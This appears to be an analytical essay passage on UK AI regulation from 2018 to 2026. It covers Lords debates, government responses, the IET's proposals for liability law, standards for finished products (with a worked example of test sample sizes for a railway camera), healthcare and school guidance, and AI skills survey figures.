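When the Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, Lord Clement-Jones called the government's reply "a mixed scorecard", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2018). He thought the education department had been defensive about skills shortages. Baroness Grender, another member of the committee, asked the government to reconsider the competition for tools to audit datasets, which she described as simple and cheap. Lord Henley, who spoke for the government, did not address her request.

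Lord Henley promised that the Centre would look for gaps in regulation and publish its strategy the following spring. He warned against repeating the early rule that a man with a red flag had to walk in front of every motor car. That is a fair objection to rules that would slow down all AI, but a weaker one to requiring safety tests. He gave the government's reply five or six out of ten, "or perhaps a little more".

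### The 2020 follow-up

The Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's select committees, reviewed progress two years later in *No Room for Complacency*. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the committee mainly concluded that the government needed to coordinate AI policy better and to move from deciding on ethical principles to putting them into practice.

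It asked the Centre to publish national standards in two parts, one for developing AI and one for using it. It still preferred sector regulators to a general law, but thought their staff needed training in the risks of AI, and wanted the Information Commissioner's Office to provide a course by July 2021. It also called for a training scheme to help people work alongside AI, a five-year strategy and a Cabinet committee to direct policy.

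Ministers replied in the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They were still considering what the Centre should do, and its planned functions did not include setting standards. A working group would discuss the course for regulators, which ministers said "may" follow. On skills, they reported 1,000 more PhDs and 2,500 conversion courses, with 1,000 scholarships for people from under-represented groups. The 2018 report had asked for conversion courses, so this was one of its more successful proposals. The Lords debated the follow-up on 25 May 2022, 17 months after it came out (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

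### UK law in late 2026

Existing laws, such as those on data protection and online safety, cover some uses of AI. In the 2024 King's Speech, the Labour government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed them. In a Lords debate in June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones called the promise a manifesto commitment "abandoned without explanation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He now wants a cross-sector framework, a step the 2018 report left open.

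Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, because regulators understand their own sectors. The government had written to 19 regulators in January, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. This approach is close to what the committee recommended in 2018, and to UKCRC's view that rules should focus on applications.

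By the autumn, ministers were considering more direct powers. In September Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). On 12 October he told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, which can act on their own, and said he would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services.

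The government then proposed a new clause for that bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This could partly address UKCRC's 2017 complaint that outsiders could not see the data from companies' tests.

A dedicated AI law looks further off. The government wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has argued that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models. His argument is stronger for general-purpose models, which developers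 might withhold from Britain, than for particular uses of AI. A company that wants to sell a camera system to British railways, for example, has to meet British rules.

### The IET's case for more law

In 2022 the IET submitted evidence, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI) inquiry*, to a House of Commons inquiry, asking for more legislation and better guidance. It wanted the law to settle who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, how to punish misuse, and which data developers may use. It pointed out that someone injured by a conventional machine can often show that the operator was negligent, whereas a person overseeing an AI system may have done nothing wrong.

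The IET wanted the government to pay a trusted institution to write standards or codes of practice. It suggested the British Standards Institution or the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work. The standards or codes would give courts an accepted practice to compare an engineer's work with, but would not be legally binding. The IET offered ten headings as a starting point, including data, specification, human factors, and verification and validation. The headings are a useful checklist for a safety argument, but they don't define how much evidence is enough.

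The IET also proposed an oversight body, perhaps within the HSE, to coordinate guidance and impose sanctions. It repeated the proposal in 2023 in response to a government white paper that left existing regulators to apply a set of common principles. The IET's *AI regulation* warned that regulators might contradict one another and that some industries might have no obvious regulator. The IET wanted a statutory duty on regulators to apply the principles and could foresee no equivalent alternative. It also asked for an ethics board with varied membership.

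The table compares these and later requests with UKCRC's 2017 response. That response was not IET policy, so the comparison can show where the IET has taken up the panel's concerns, but not whether it has changed its position.

| Subject | UKCRC in 2017 | The IET since 2022 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Update the law | Legislate on who is responsible | Continues |
| Consistency between sectors | Study consistent ways to regulate | Create an oversight body with sanctions | Continues, with a new remedy |
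| Regulators | New bodies for transport | A statutory duty on regulators in every sector | New |
| Evidence of safety | Existing methods fall short; very broad testing | Standards for assessing finished products | Continues, with a new remedy |
| Transparency | Few guarantees | More openness about training data and operation | Different emphasis |
| Ethics | Fund studies of ethics and law | An ethics board, and ethics as the first test of government uses | New |
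| Skills | Better computing lessons and lifelong learning | Funded short courses in AI | Continues, but more specific |

### Standards for a finished product

The IET made its most distinctive request in *The Institution of Engineering and Technology's position statement on AI*, which is undated but was written after the 2024 election. The IET argued that standards already recommend how to develop an AI product and hand it over to users, but that few cover how to assess whether the product itself is safe and effective.

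A development standard for the railway camera might require a company to record where its training pictures came from, keep every version of the software and have independent engineers review its work. Two companies could follow that standard equally well, yet one could produce a camera that misses 1 person in 10,000 in snow and the other a camera that misses 1 in 100. A standard for the finished product would set the test conditions, the highest acceptable miss rate and the amount of evidence needed, so the second camera should fail.

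Such a standard is hard to write because a test that rules out bad cameras can also fail good ones. Suppose it requires 95 per cent confidence that the camera misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 in each of twenty conditions, such as fog or low sun. A company could show this with 3,000 independent pictures per condition and no misses. But a camera that misses only 1 person in 10,000, ten times better than required, would pass all twenty conditions only about once in 400 attempts. If the standard instead allowed up to three misses in 7,800 pictures per condition, the confidence would be about the same and the good camera would pass about 85 per cent of the time, but the company would need 156,000 pictures in total instead of 60,000.

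A development standard would still be necessary, because no list of conditions is complete and good records help engineers find the cause of a failure. The product standard would have to differ between uses, since an acceptable miss rate for a railway camera would not apply to a tool that summarises letters. The IET did not propose any pass marks, but it asked for tools to help developers prove to regulators that their products are safe, and for guidelines on how to report the evidence, which UKCRC had not requested.

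The UK already tests some finished AI systems. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the government's AI Security Institute had examined more than 30 models for potentially harmful capabilities. These tests can show whether a model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, but not whether a particular product is good enough to use on a railway or in a hospital.

The IET wanted to fund the new standards with money moved from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It said these models needed "a high input with little return". That judgement now looks wrong. By June 2026 ministers were telling Parliament that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was a significant step up in cyber capabilities.

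### Government, hospitals and schools

The IET's later submissions apply these ideas to public services. In *Use of AI in government* (2025), the IET asked departments to make ethics the first criterion for judging any use of AI. It also suggested that they consider complying with the EU's AI Act, since the UK has no equivalent.

In 2026 the IET told a commission on AI in healthcare that a body, possibly the medicines regulator, should assess whether a tool is useful, usable and good value as well as safe and effective. Its *Response to the AI Healthcare Commission Consultation* cites a 2025 study of doctors who had used AI to help with colonoscopies, whose detection rate fell by about a fifth when they no longer had it. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this, so an assessment of the finished product may need to include the people who use it.

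The healthcare submission also recommends continuous monitoring for drift, a gradual change in how a system performs. This partly answers UKCRC's worry about systems that change after testing. The IET has not been consistent about who should do the monitoring. The healthcare submission gives the job to developers, with staff reporting problems, but the submission on government makes users responsible for a model's continued learning and safety. The first arrangement is more realistic, because a civil servant cannot usually retest a product a company has supplied.

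For schools, the IET's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education Inquiry Response* (2026) asks for up-to-date official guidance, central procurement of suitable tools, and a short module on responsible use for teachers, pupils and parents.

### Skills and the survey figures

Short courses are the IET's most persistent request on skills. In 2023 it asked the government to fund them so that employees could keep retraining, and in 2025 it wanted them to be as strictly compulsory for government staff as data protection training. Its position statement says that existing schemes, such as funded PhDs and skills bootcamps, do too little for technicians and chartered engineers. This criticism is reasonable, because the government's promises in 2018 and 2021 concentrated on PhDs, master's degrees and conversion courses.

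The evidence comes mainly from a survey of engineering employers, which the IET dates to 2022 in one paper and 2023 in others. Among employers that expected AI to be important to them, 50 per cent said they lacked the necessary skills. The IET also reports that 32 per cent of employers had an AI skills gap at technician level and that 46 per cent said senior managers did not understand AI. It does not make clear whether these two figures cover all employers or only those that expected AI to be important.

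A separate IET survey from 2023 found that 29 per cent of respondents were concerned about a lack of information, skills or confidence in using AI. In the IET's 2025 survey of engineering employers, 58 per cent used AI and another 23 per cent planned to. The submissions give no sample sizes for these surveys, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are.

The older figures are still in use. In January 2026 Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that six in ten engineering employers used AI, yet "46% of senior management do not understand it", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). He combined the 2025 survey with the earlier one and presented a share of employers as a share of managers.
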